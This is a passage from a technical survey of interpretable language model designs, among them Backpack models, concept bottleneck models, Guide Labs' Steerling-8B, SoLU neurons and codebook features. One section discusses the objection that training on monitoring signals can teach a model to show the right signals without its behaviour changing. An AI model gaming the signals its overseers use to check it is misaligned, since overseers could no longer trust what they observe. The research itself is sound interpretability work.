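Going from one sense to four cut perplexity by almost a quarter while making the model less than 2 percent larger, so size alone can hardly explain the gain. With a single sense, the transformer can decide only how much each word counts. "Pizza" then has one list of scores, which must be used both when the next word is "cutter" and when the text is about food in general. With several senses, the transformer can make one of a word's lists count more and another less. The effect of going from 16 senses to 64 is harder to interpret because that change also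 added about 20 million weights.

Giving a Backpack more senses doesn't necessarily make them more readable. Skianis and colleagues counted how many senses had a correlation above 0.6 with the WordSim-353 ratings. Among Backpacks of the original type, the one with 16 senses had 6 and the one with 64 had 8. Most of the extra senses must have helped prediction in a way this test doesn't measure.

### Words made of several characters

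A Backpack is easiest to read when each token is a word with its own meaning. Sun and Hewitt tested a harder case, a Chinese Backpack whose tokens are single characters. Most Chinese words have two or more characters, and a word's meaning often doesn't follow from the meanings of its characters. The larger model Sun and Hewitt trained has 134 million weights and predicts text about as well as a transformer with 104 million.

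Its senses specialised too. For the character 天 ("sky" or "day"), sense 10 favours characters that complete a word, such as the second character of the city name Tianjin. Sense 12 favours related characters, including those for "early" and "night". For 进 ("enter"), sense 12 favours "walk" but also "blanket".

Sun and Hewitt thought the model might form a word's meaning by mixing the senses of its characters in fixed proportions. For 326 words, they measured each character's share of the weight across a range of prompts. The shares varied by at most 10 percent in 85 percent of cases for idioms, 70 percent for compound words such as 手机 ("telephone", literally "hand machine") and 61 percent for loanwords, whose characters only stand for sounds. This supports the idea, although the shares for some words varied a good deal and Sun and Hewitt couldn't say why.

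On two tests of Chinese word similarity, averaging one of the model's senses across each word's characters gave correlations of 0.38 and 0.43 with human ratings, compared with 0.23 and 0.33 for the transformer's embeddings. Word2vec vectors trained on whole words scored 0.56 and 0.63, so these averages miss much of a Chinese word's meaning.

A prediction can be decomposed exactly and still be hard to explain. For example, given the first three characters of the idiom 画蛇添足 ("draw a snake and add feet", meaning to spoil something by overdoing it), the model correctly predicted the fourth. But Sun and Hewitt found that no single sense strongly favoured that character. It became the top prediction only when the model added all the senses together.

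### Weights below zero

In the original design, context can ignore a sense but can't use it as evidence against the tokens it favours. In a text about money, the river sense of "bank" can at best get a weight near zero. Skianis and colleagues changed this by computing two sets of softmax weights and subtracting one from the other:

α = softmax(first scores) − λ × softmax(second scores)

Here λ is a number that the model learns for each sense. The prediction is still a linear sum, so the contributions remain exact. In one example, the weight on the river sense of "bank" was −0.10 in a sentence about rivers and −0.50 in one about finance. In an original Backpack, the weight barely changed, from 0.07 to 0.06. This modification to the model also lowered perplexity somewhat.

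Negative weights make senses harder to interpret. Readers can no longer tell what a sense will favour from its list of top tokens alone, because a negative weight reverses the list's effect, so they have to check the sign each time. The "bank" case also isn't typical. Skianis and colleagues found that removing negative weights did slightly less harm after words with eight or more meanings than after words with one, and the most harm after punctuation and word fragments. If the weights were mainly used to suppress wrong meanings, removing them should do the most harm after ambiguous words. The researchers conclude that negative weights have a more general function.

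### Senses in existing models

Most strong models are ordinary transformers, so it would be useful to turn one into a Backpack. Cruz and Aji (2026) tried this with SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*. Its perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357, depending on the method. They suspect that the model's final vectors vary in too many directions for a few senses to reproduce. Their converted model has 32 senses per token, but the 32 most important directions cover only 85 percent of the variation, and covering 95 percent takes 287. They don't present this as a proof, and a Backpack adds up the senses of every token in the text, so it has many more than 32 vectors to work with.

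Their alternative leaves the transformer as it is and adds a sum of senses M to its final vector B:

H = B + gM

The number g starts at zero and is adjusted during training. The learned senses are fairly readable; those for "article" include one close to "published", one close to "newspaper" and one close to "judiciary". Perplexity stayed at about 25.1. But setting g to zero restores the original model, which predicts almost equally well, so the senses account for hardly any of the model's predictive skill. In Guide Labs' terms, this design's coverage is probably very low.

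A Backpack trained as one from the start can also learn a new language through its senses. In *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026) adapted an English Backpack to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish. They trained it to predict text in the new language while giving each sentence and its translation similar sums of senses. On most tests it came close to models trained from scratch on two to four times as much text. The relations among a word's senses carried over only in part, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.30 between English words and their translations, compared with 0.16 to 0.21 without the training to match sums. Cruz and colleagues caution that a Backpack's senses are "not discrete, interpretable categories".

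### The transformer that sets the weights

Even with readable senses, a prediction can have many terms. A text of 512 tokens with 16 senses each gives 8,192 terms per logit, though a few of them often matter most. In the original type of Backpack, Skianis and colleagues found that removing the ten largest terms cut the target token's probability by a factor of about 33 on average, while keeping only those ten left it at roughly a quarter of its original value. A few terms don't always explain a prediction, however, as the idiom about the snake shows.

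The more serious limit is that the weights on the sense vectors come from an ordinary transformer, which holds 124 million of the 170 million parameters in Hewitt and colleagues' largest model. In the "river bank" example, suppose the transformer had given sense 1 weights of 0.2 for "river" and 0.8 for "bank", instead of the reverse. The sense vectors would be the same, but "loan" would become the most likely next token, at 53 percent, and "erosion" would drop to 26 percent. A reader could see that these two weights made the difference, but finding out why the transformer produced them would require the same post-hoc methods as for any other transformer.

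Suppose a Backpack answers "French" to the Darrieux prompt because a sense of her name favours that token. If the prompt ended in "is not", the same senses would still be available, and only the weights could account for the "not". Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a sum of senses can cope with negation because a transformer that recognises the "not" can shift the weights to other senses in the text. But the model would then handle the negation entirely in its unreadable part, the transformer that sets the weights. They answer "No, but we believe no architecture is" to the question of whether Backpacks are inherently interpretable.

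## Predictions routed through named concepts

Nobody chooses what a Backpack's senses stand for, so researchers have to interpret them after training. In a concept bottleneck model, researchers choose the names first and train one variable to match each name. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classifiers in 2020. In the notation of Madsen and colleagues, it computes

x → c → y

where x is the input, c is a list of concept activations and y is the prediction. For a photograph of a bird, c might include "red wings" and "hooked beak", and the second step would work out the species from those numbers alone. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as for the species. One loss compares c with the concept labels and another compares y with the correct species. If the second step is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of the concepts, and a person can read off how much each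 one contributed.

### Leakage

A "sports" variable can also carry information about gender, a problem called leakage, because its activation can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the activation is 0.95 in match reports about men and 0.85 in match reports about women. Both values are high, so the variable is a good detector of sport. But if "sports" has a weight of 20 on the logit for "he", the two activations contribute 19 and 17, and that difference of 2 makes the odds of "he" about seven times as high in the reports about men. A reader can see that "sports" contributed 19, but can't tell from the name that gender affected that number.

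Leakage arises when training lets the prediction loss change the concept activations, because extra information in them lowers that loss. Koh and colleagues prevented this by training the two steps separately. They trained the second step on the true concept labels, which are always 0 or 1, so it could not learn that 0.95 and 0.85 mean different things.

The drawback is that predictions get worse if the concepts leave out anything the task needs. Language modelling needs a lot of information, since knowing that the concepts are "France" and "film actors" doesn't determine whether the next token is "French", "Paris" or a comma. Barbiero and colleagues trained a small language model with a pure bottleneck of 623 concepts on simple children's stories. Its perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary transformer of similar size.

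### Adding a channel without names

Most concept-based language models have a second channel for information that the named concepts miss. If this channel also contains information about sports, setting the "sports" variable to zero may have little effect, because the output layer can still get that information from the second channel.

CB-LLM, which Chung-En Sun and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, uses adversarial training to prevent this. A classifier is trained to recover the concept labels from the unnamed channel, while the channel is trained to make it fail. If that works, the named variables are the only source of concept information, and changing them should change the text. The classifier's failure is limited evidence, though, because a more powerful classifier might still recover the information. The concept sets were also small. For news articles, they consisted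 of categories such as world, sport, business and technology, which Madsen and colleagues consider far too narrow for a general model.

CoCoMix needs no human-chosen labels because it takes its concepts from another model's sparse autoencoder. But it leaves the original content of the hidden vectors in place, so predictions can bypass the concepts.

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is the largest attempt so far to combine named concepts with an unnamed channel. It has 8 billion weights, and the company trained it from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens.

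### How Guide Labs made 33,732 labels

Guide Labs needed a collection of text labelled with concepts to train named concepts, but none was large enough. So the company built Atlas, a labelling system in which language models do almost all the work.

Guide Labs first sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic writing, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens. Mistral-Small, an open language model with 24 billion weights, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. For example, it gave a passage about the odds of finding a rare Pokémon the tags "shiny-mechanics", "random-generation" and "informational-guide". In total, it wrote about 14 million different tags.

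Guide Labs then grouped the tags by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would belong to the same concept. A clustering program sorted them into 80,000 groups, and Mistral-Small scored how coherent each group was. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 groups, had the model name and describe the others, and merged near-duplicates until just over 33,000 concepts remained. Science accounts for 38 percent of the library.

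Finally, the company trained a smaller network, the annotator, to assign these concepts to new text, and ran it on 11 billion chunks. The 33,732 labels include about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for topics relevant to alignment.

The labels became less accurate at each step. Another language model rated their relevance to their chunks from 1 to 5, where 2 means that the concept is at least minimally present. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the annotator's labels for new text 2.94. The last figure matters most because Steerling learned from the annotator's labels. On small samples of the tags and concepts, humans gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the judge's.

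### The blind label study

A language model can write a plausible name for a meaningless group of tags, so Guide Labs tested whether people would recognise the concepts. For each concept c, the researchers listed the words w with the highest lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If a word makes up 1 in 1,000 words overall but 1 in 50 in the chunks with a certain label, its lift for that label is 20. Nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts, without the Atlas names, and wrote their own. They rated the list as a recognisable concept in 55 percent of their responses and as incoherent in 17 percent.

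Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. They didn't know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept whose name has a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject hierarchy | 2.08 |

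The low scores for the wrong names show that the raters paid attention to the words. An Atlas name beat a human one with probability 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66). This is decent evidence that Mistral-Small names word lists at least as well as a few non-specialist readers, but the study covered only 34 concepts, or 0.1 percent of the library. It also tested the names against the labelled text and not against Steerling's variables, which could have picked up other information during training.

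### The split of the hidden vector

In an ordinary transformer, the final vector h goes directly to the output weights. Steerling has a concept module in between. One small network reads h and gives each named concept i an activation k_i between 0 and 1. Another gives each unnamed concept j an activation u_j. There are about 100,000 unnamed concepts, and their meanings are left to training. Each concept also has a learned vector, K_i or U_j, that stays the same in every text. The module computes

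k̂ = sum over i of k_i K_i

û = sum over j of u_j U_j

ε = h − k̂ − û

where ε is the residual. (Guide Labs calls the named concepts "known" and the unnamed ones "unknown".) The module passes the sum k̂ + û + ε to the output weights, so the logit of token y is

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

and a single named concept contributes k_i × (K_i·W_y).

Suppose h is (2.0, 1.5) after the Darrieux prompt and the output weights for "French" are (1, 2). Two named concepts and one unnamed concept are active.

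| Part | Activation | Vector | Weighted vector | Contribution to "French" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 0.9 | (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9) | 2.7 |
| "Film actors" | 0.5 | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.8 | (0.5, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 2.0 |
| Residual | | | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.8 |
| Sum | | | (2.0, 1.5) | 5.0 |

If a researcher sets "France" to zero and leaves the residual unchanged, the logit falls by 2.7. But if the module recomputes the residual after the change, ε becomes (1.1, 1.2) and contributes 3.5. This includes the 2.7 that "France" used to contribute, so the logit is still 5.0.

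This happens because the residual is defined as whatever is missing from h, so the sum always equals h. In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, Barbiero (2026) wrote out Steerling's main operations in 33 lines of code, where one line subtracts the concept vectors from the hidden vector and the next adds them back. This is again the trivial exact split, unless training gives the concepts a real role.

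*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that had no residual. That version passed only k̂ + û to the output weights, so every prediction had to go through the concepts, although many of them had no names.

### Four losses

Guide Labs trains the whole model on a weighted sum of four losses. The first is the usual loss for predicting text.

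The second, the concept loss, trains the named activations to match the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't mark which tokens express the concept, so the model first combines the activations k_c,t of concept c at the chunk's tokens t:

P(c in chunk) = 1 − (product over t of (1 − k_c,t))

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, the formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78, which the loss compares with the label. One strong activation can make this probability high, but so can many weak ones. An activation of 0.02 at each of 150 tokens gives a probability of 0.95. The loss therefore does little to teach the model where in a chunk a concept occurs. It also treats every concept without a label as absent. Ismail and colleagues describe such concepts as "unknown", since the annotator may have missed them, but the formula still penalises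 the model for detecting them.

The third, the reconstruction loss, trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the vectors of the correct named concepts. This shrinks the residual by moving its contents into the unnamed concepts, but it doesn't make the named concepts more important.

The fourth, the independence loss, penalises covariance between k̂ and û to stop the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones. Covariance measures only linear relationships. For example, a number that is −1, 0 or 1 equally often has zero covariance with its own square, even though it fully determines the square. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the output layer is also linear. The penalty compares only the named and unnamed parts, so the residual can still contain information about named concepts.

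### The pressure to use the concepts

The concept module normally doesn't change h, so the text-prediction loss would be the same whatever the concept vectors contained. Guide Labs uses two training methods to make the concepts matter.

One is dropout, which randomly removes values from the residual during training, so the model has to rely more on k̂ and û to predict the text.

The other is teacher forcing. With some probability, the training program replaces the predicted k̂ with the version computed from the correct labels. This is Koh and colleagues' remedy for leakage, applied only some of the time. Guide Labs does it at every step at first, because the early predictions are poor, and less often later. When the model uses the predicted k̂ instead, the text-prediction loss can still push extra information into the named activations, so some leakage remains possible.

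The program also sometimes replaces û with its ideal value, which is h minus the correct k̂. When it makes both replacements, the two parts add up to exactly h, so the concepts again make no difference. At the start of training it always makes both, so the model learns to predict text much as an ordinary transformer does. Pressure to use the concepts builds only as the replacements become less frequent.

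Neither method distinguishes much between named and unnamed concepts. When dropout removes part of the residual, the model can compensate with either kind, and there are three times as many unnamed ones.

### Why Steerling fills in masked tokens

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore missing tokens instead of always predicting the next one. During training, some tokens are replaced with a mask token, and the model predicts the originals. The fraction of masked tokens varies at random from almost none to nearly all. To write new text, the model starts with a block of masks, fills them in over several steps in any order, and then moves on to the next block. Within a block, each position can use information from both sides, but not from later blocks. The model can therefore store and reuse its computations for finished blocks, as ordinary language models do.

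Guide Labs chose a diffusion model mainly to measure how much each word of a prompt matters, which requires comparing the prompt with a version that lacks the word. Masks appeared throughout Steerling's training, so the comparison meets the company's validity condition, which a next-token model would fail. The company also chose this type of model because concepts such as "Mediterranean cuisine" usually span several words, and a diffusion model predicts several tokens together.

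The concept module doesn't depend on diffusion. Ismail and colleagues also added it to ordinary next-token models. The mask token makes it easier to attribute an output to the input words, but it doesn't affect whether the variable called "France" represents France.

### The measurements at 8 billion weights

Guide Labs reports four measures of Steerling-8B's interpretability, all from its own tests.

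| Measure | Result | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0 |
| Independence loss | 1.550 | 0 |
| Concept contribution | 0.876 | 1 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.77 | 5 |

The low concept loss is weak evidence of detection because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In Guide Labs' tests, the annotator assigned about eight concepts per chunk. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a better measure, an AUC of 96.2 percent, which is the probability that a concept's activation is higher in a text with the concept than in one without it. This is strong evidence that the named variables detect their concepts, at least as Atlas labels them.

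Known concept alignment measures how well the tokens that each concept vector favours most match the concept's name, as rated by a language model. The average rating of 3.77 is fairly good, especially since no loss directly trained the vectors to favour matching words. The test would probably miss leakage, though, because a "sports" vector could favour "match" and "goal" while its activation also depended on gender.

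The concept contribution is the figure that bears most directly on whether predictions go through the concepts. For each prediction, it is

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

In the Darrieux example, this is (2.2 + 2.0) / 5.0, or 0.84. The named concepts account for 0.44, and the other 0.40 comes from an unnamed concept. The result would also be 0.84 if the named concepts contributed 0.1 and the unnamed one 4.1. So Steerling's 0.876 is an upper limit on the named share, which could be much lower. The release post's similar figure, over 84 percent, also combines named and unnamed concepts. Guide Labs' coverage condition concerns variables that come with a description, so on a strict reading the unnamed concepts don't count towards it. People could name them after training, but that would be post-hoc interpretation.

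The formula can also give a high value when the concepts cancel each other out. If the named concepts add 5 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or about 0.91, even though the logit of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

### The objection to training on labels

After the release, a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objected that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname in AI safety for training a model on the signals people use to monitor it. Such training can teach a model to produce the right signals without changing the behaviour they are supposed to reveal.

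The objection is partly too strong. The concept vectors are terms in the sum that produces the logits, so changing one while holding everything else fixed changes the output. Changing a probe fitted to a finished model does not. But the objection is right that the evidence has a gap, because the concept loss trains a variable to detect France whether or not the model uses that variable to answer questions about France. A model could detect the named concepts accurately and still make most of its predictions from information in the unnamed concepts and the residual.

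Guide Labs partly answers this objection in its release post, which reports that removing the residual altogether had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. This is better evidence than the contribution figure because it measures what the model can do without the residual, and it suggests that most of Steerling's ability is unlikely to depend on the residual. But the test left the unnamed concepts in place. To answer the objection for named concepts, someone would have to remove the unnamed ones too and measure how much ability was left.

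In a related comparison on their earlier models, Ismail and colleagues trained probes to detect the named concepts from either the named part of the hidden vector or the rest. The probes did better with the named part, so that part has more of the relevant information, but the rest may still contain enough for the model to make its predictions without the named part.

### Four designs at small scale

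Barbiero and colleagues, who don't work for Guide Labs, compared four kinds of concept model, each with between 5 and 10 million weights. All were trained on the same children's stories, with 623 concepts that the researchers extracted by following the Atlas method. The fourth design in the table is the researchers' own. Its concept part learns to predict as well as it can on its own. During the same training run, the residual learns to correct the concept part's errors but cannot influence that part.

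| Design | Perplexity | Average effect of changing a concept on the next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pure bottleneck | More than 10 times the opaque baseline's | Used as the reference |
| Bottleneck with an unrestricted residual | Close to the baseline's | About a third of the reference |
| Steerling-like model | Close to the baseline's | Smallest of the four |
| Bottleneck with an isolated residual | Lowest of the four | About two thirds of the reference |

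All four models detected concepts accurately. The model with the unrestricted residual was slightly more accurate than the pure bottleneck, although its concepts had only a third of the effect. This supports the forum objection in general terms, since a model's concepts can be accurate and still have little influence on its predictions.

The result for the Steerling-like model is harder to interpret because it isn't strictly comparable with the other three. In those models, the researchers changed the concept activations directly. Here they used Guide Labs' steering method, which adds a concept's vector to the hidden vectors in earlier layers, and the remaining layers then process the change before it reaches the concept module.

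In a second test, the researchers measured how much probability each model gave to words related to a group of concepts. The Steerling-like model responded most sharply. Suppressing the concepts brought the probability close to zero, and adding them raised it to about the level of the pure bottleneck. This shows that the concept vectors are useful for controlling the text. It is weaker evidence for the contributions the module reports, because adding a vector in earlier layers can change the named part, the unnamed part and the residual at once.

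When the researchers switched off the residual in the isolated design, leaving only the named concepts, perplexity rose to roughly the level of the pure bottleneck. In these small models, the named concepts alone were far from enough to predict text well. Steerling-8B has over 50 times as many named concepts, so its named concepts may do better, but its vocabulary is also 50 times larger and its training text is far more varied.

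### An outside test of Steerling-8B

Barbiero and colleagues also tested Steerling-8B itself to see how many named concepts its predictions effectively depend on. They compared the directions in which a small change to the input affects the vector that goes to the output weights with the directions in which it affects the K most active named concepts. The score is 0 if the first set of directions lies entirely within the second, and 1 if the two have nothing in common. It fell below 0.1 when K reached about 500, or 1.5 percent of the library.

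The researchers conclude that named concepts substantially mediate Steerling's predictions. For comparison, they applied the same kind of test to the written reasoning of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, and got scores above 0.8. But they excluded the unnamed concepts, the largest alternative to the named ones, from the Steerling computation before measuring anything. The result describes how the named concepts behave without the unnamed ones, and leaves open how much the full model relies on them.

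Even 500 concepts are too many for a person to check for each prediction. Barbiero and colleagues tried keeping only the 16 most active. The output then depended on exactly those 16, as intended, but the predictions became worse, and the researchers don't recommend using the model this way.

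## Units that each stand for one thing

Guide Labs had to prepare 33,732 labels before it could train its named concepts. Other researchers use no labels and instead try to make a model's units monosemantic, so that each responds to a single property of the text. They find out afterwards what that property is. Depending on the design, a unit may be a neuron, a vector from a learned list or a small network.

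### Rare activity and single meaning

Most of these designs rely on sparsity, which means that nearly all units are at zero on any given token. If only a few units can be active at once, spreading one feature over many of them is wasteful, so training tends to concentrate it in fewer units. But two rare features can still share a unit. If 1 token in 2,000 belongs to a web address and another 1 in 2,000 is about tennis, a neuron that responds to both is inactive on 99.9 percent of tokens but has two unrelated meanings. Conversely, a neuron that responds only to French has a single meaning, even though it may be active on a tenth of all tokens.

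A unit that is always clearly on or off isn't necessarily readable either. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, built a model whose units have activations v between 0 and 1, and added a penalty of v(1 − v) to push each one towards an end of the range. Averaged over many tokens, this penalty equals

μ(1 − μ) − var(v)

where μ is the unit's mean activation and var(v) its variance. A unit that is 1 on a tenth of the tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, so its penalty is zero. A unit stuck at 0 on every token also has a penalty of zero. Under strong pressure, training produced many such dead units, and Oskin had to add a second penalty for units that vary too little. By Oskin's own measure, 78 percent of the on-off units in the feed-forward layers then responded clearly and in a way that depended on context. Only about half had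 an effect on the output that matched some category of words. Detecting something cleanly and having a meaning that people can name are therefore separate properties, and a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

### Equal loss with different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found a case in which monosemantic neurons don't make a model's predictions worse. The theory of superposition implies that they should, because it holds that overlapping features lower a model's error.

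The researchers generated inputs from 512 artificial features. Each feature was present with a probability of 1/64, so a typical input contained eight, and each had a random strength between 0 and 1. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 numbers into 64. A network with one hidden layer, usually of 1,024 ReLU neurons, then had to recover the original 512. Because the researchers knew all the features, they could score each neuron:

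r = (response to its strongest feature) / (sum of its responses to all features)

A neuron that responds with 0.6 to one feature and 0.2 to each of two others has a score of 0.6. Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic if its score was above 0.999.

They trained several copies of the network that differed only in the learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes. All reached the same loss, but their neurons were very different. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two.

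The monosemantic neurons also had negative biases. The bias is the learned number b in a neuron's output, ReLU(w·x + b). Because 512 features share 64 input dimensions, every neuron picks up faint signals from features other than its own, and a negative bias acts as a threshold that blocks them. With b = −0.3, a signal of 0.2 from another feature produces no output, while a signal of 0.9 from the neuron's own feature produces 0.6.

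Jermyn and colleagues used this observation to steer training. They started all the biases near −1, so low that no neuron was active and the network couldn't learn. They then gradually shrank the biases toward zero until neurons began to respond, and stopped shrinking them halfway through training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. A direct penalty on activity could work equally well, but it harmed the task when too strong and left neurons polysemantic when too weak.

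The result depends on having enough neurons. There were 512 features, and the networks with negative starting biases did slightly better than the others when they had more than 512 neurons, but slightly worse when they had between 256 and 512. Nobody knows how many features a language has, and wider layers take more compute to run. Removing connections at random to reduce the compute raised the loss significantly. The inputs also have to be sparse. When a typical input contained about 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions, hardly any monosemantic neurons remained.

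Even the cleanest networks kept some polysemantic neurons. The main experiment had 65, one more than the number of input dimensions, and they responded to most features. Jermyn and colleagues found that together these neurons compute a nearly linear function that slightly raises the network's estimate of each feature. The researchers could explain why there were about 64 but not why there was one extra. On a harder task involving absolute values, the starting bias alone was not enough, and they call the method "somewhat fragile".

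So two networks can do a task equally well but differ greatly in how readable they are, and the training procedure can determine which one emerges. Testing whether this holds for language is much harder, because no one has the list of true features needed to compute r.

### Neurons that compete

A few months earlier, Anthropic researchers had tried something similar in real language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that feed-forward layers apply to their neurons. Many transformers use a smooth relative of ReLU called GeLU, which is roughly x × sigmoid(1.7x) and treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

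SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The activation function multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax weight. The weights sum to one, so a strongly active neuron reduces the output of the others.

| Input | Softmax weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | 0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02 | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0.25 each | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

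In the first row, a ratio of 4 to 1 between strong and weak neurons becomes about 80 to 1. The other two inputs are vectors that both have length 4. The one that lies on a single neuron keeps 95 percent of its length, while the one spread over four neurons keeps only a quarter. Giving a feature its own neuron therefore lets it have a larger effect on later layers than spreading it over several.

On its own, SoLU made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation (LayerNorm) after it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the layer's values and divides the result by their standard deviation.

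To measure readability, three of the researchers rated neurons without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes on about 20 passages in which it was strongly active. The neuron counted as interpretable if one rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, the raters judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model.

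In models with up to 40 layers, about 35 percent of ordinary neurons and 60 percent of SoLU neurons passed. In the largest pair, with 64 layers and 50 billion weights, the figures were 33 and 42 percent. The researchers suggest that neurons in bigger models may stand for subtler things that a rater can't recognise in two minutes, but they did not test this. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so part of the gain probably did not come from competition between neurons.

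Some of the neurons were very specific. In a one-layer model, one neuron was active on base64, a way of writing data as strings of mixed letters and digits. Its output weights raised the logits of tokens found in such strings and lowered those of common English words. This is good evidence for the interpretation because the neuron's effect matches the inputs that activate it. In larger models, one neuron was active on the word "die" only in German text, and another on numbers only when they counted people.

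### Features hidden at small magnitudes

The added normalisation undoes much of what SoLU does. Take the input (1, 1, 0, 0), a weak feature spread over two neurons. SoLU turns it into (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), and LayerNorm turns that into (1, 1, −1, −1). An input four times as strong, (4, 4, 0, 0), also ends up as (1, 1, −1, −1). The normalisation ignores the overall size of a vector, so a feature that SoLU has shrunk comes back at full strength as long as no dominant neuron is active at the same time. In fact, the denominator of the softmax cancels out completely:

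LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x × exp(x))

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the normalisation let their models keep two kinds of features. Features with their own neuron would dominate whenever they were present, and features spread over many neurons would take effect when no single-neuron features were present. The raters had looked at activations before the normalisation, where the spread-out features are almost invisible.

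One researcher checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description. At low activation levels, far more of them failed to fit after the normalisation than before it, as the theory of hidden features predicts. The evidence is limited because he did not sort the passages blind and examined only one neuron closely. The recovery in performance also supports the theory, because it came with a change that allowed features to overlap again.

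This finding undermines the ratings, because a rater who sees only a neuron's strongest activations learns only what it does when it is strongly active, and SoLU pushes exactly those activations towards a single meaning. The researchers later added a note to the paper saying they no longer consider the measure a good guide to designing monosemantic models. The experiment is still good evidence that a small change in architecture can make many more neurons recognisable with little loss of performance, but a recognisable neuron may also help store other features.

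### A few codes from a long list

A unit that is either fully on or off has no small magnitudes in which to hide anything. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built models out of such units. A codebook is a learned list of vectors called codes, 10,000 of them by default. For an activation vector a, the model computes the cosine similarity to every code,

sim(a, c) = (a·c) / (|a| |c|)

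picks the k most similar codes and replaces a with their sum. Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and k is 1. An activation of (0.9, 0.3) is closest to the first code, so later layers receive (1, 0). An activation of (0.8, 0.1) also becomes (1, 0), and the difference between the two is gone.

This removes a lot of information. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 16,384 bits, while a choice of one code from 10,000 holds about 14 bits and a choice of eight codes holds about 91. To limit the information lost, Tamkin and colleagues put the codebooks on the outputs of attention heads or feed-forward layers, not on the residual stream. They started with a trained model and trained it further on text prediction, adding a second loss that keeps the chosen codes close to the activations they replace.

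The first test of the method used a task with known features. A machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and moves from each to one of ten others at random. The model reads the sequence of state numbers digit by digit and predicts the next digit. To do this well, it must recognise the current state, and once it has read the first digit of the next state, it must distinguish 686 possible combinations of state and digit. Its feed-forward layers output vectors of only 128 numbers, so they can't give each combination its own coordinate.

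With one code per codebook, many codes came to represent single states. For example, code 2543 in one layer was active on the digit 0 in state 40. Used as state detectors, such codes had an average precision (the share of activations that were correct) of 97.1 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the best neurons when set to find the same share of cases. When the researchers replaced the feed-forward codes with those for another state and digit, the model's predictions became almost identical to its predictions for that state, as expected. Changing the code in just one layer had much less effect, because several layers store the same information.

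Codebooks made the model in this analysis easier to interpret but much less accurate. The machine allowed only 64 percent of the moves the model generated, compared with 97 percent without codebooks. A version that used 128 codes at a time reached 96 percent, but Tamkin and colleagues studied the codes only in the less accurate model. When many codes are active together, a feature could again be spread over a combination of them, so the results for single codes may not apply to the 128-code version.

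In the experiment, nearly every state code in the early layers was active for only one state, but more codes in later layers covered several. Those states tended to have similar continuations, which suggests that the later codes represent what comes next rather than the machine's current state. Such a code is polysemantic if each state counts as a separate meaning, but it may have a single role in the computation. Researchers who label units only by the inputs that activate them would miss that role.

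Tamkin and colleagues then trained two language models with codebooks, one with 21 million weights on children's stories and one with 410 million on Wikipedia articles. They found codes for names beginning with "B", months of the year, football and fire. Codes were sometimes active on unexpected words, such as one for passages about fighting that responded to "the" but not to "quarrel" next to it. The researchers suspect that the model stores information at nearby tokens, where attention can retrieve it later.

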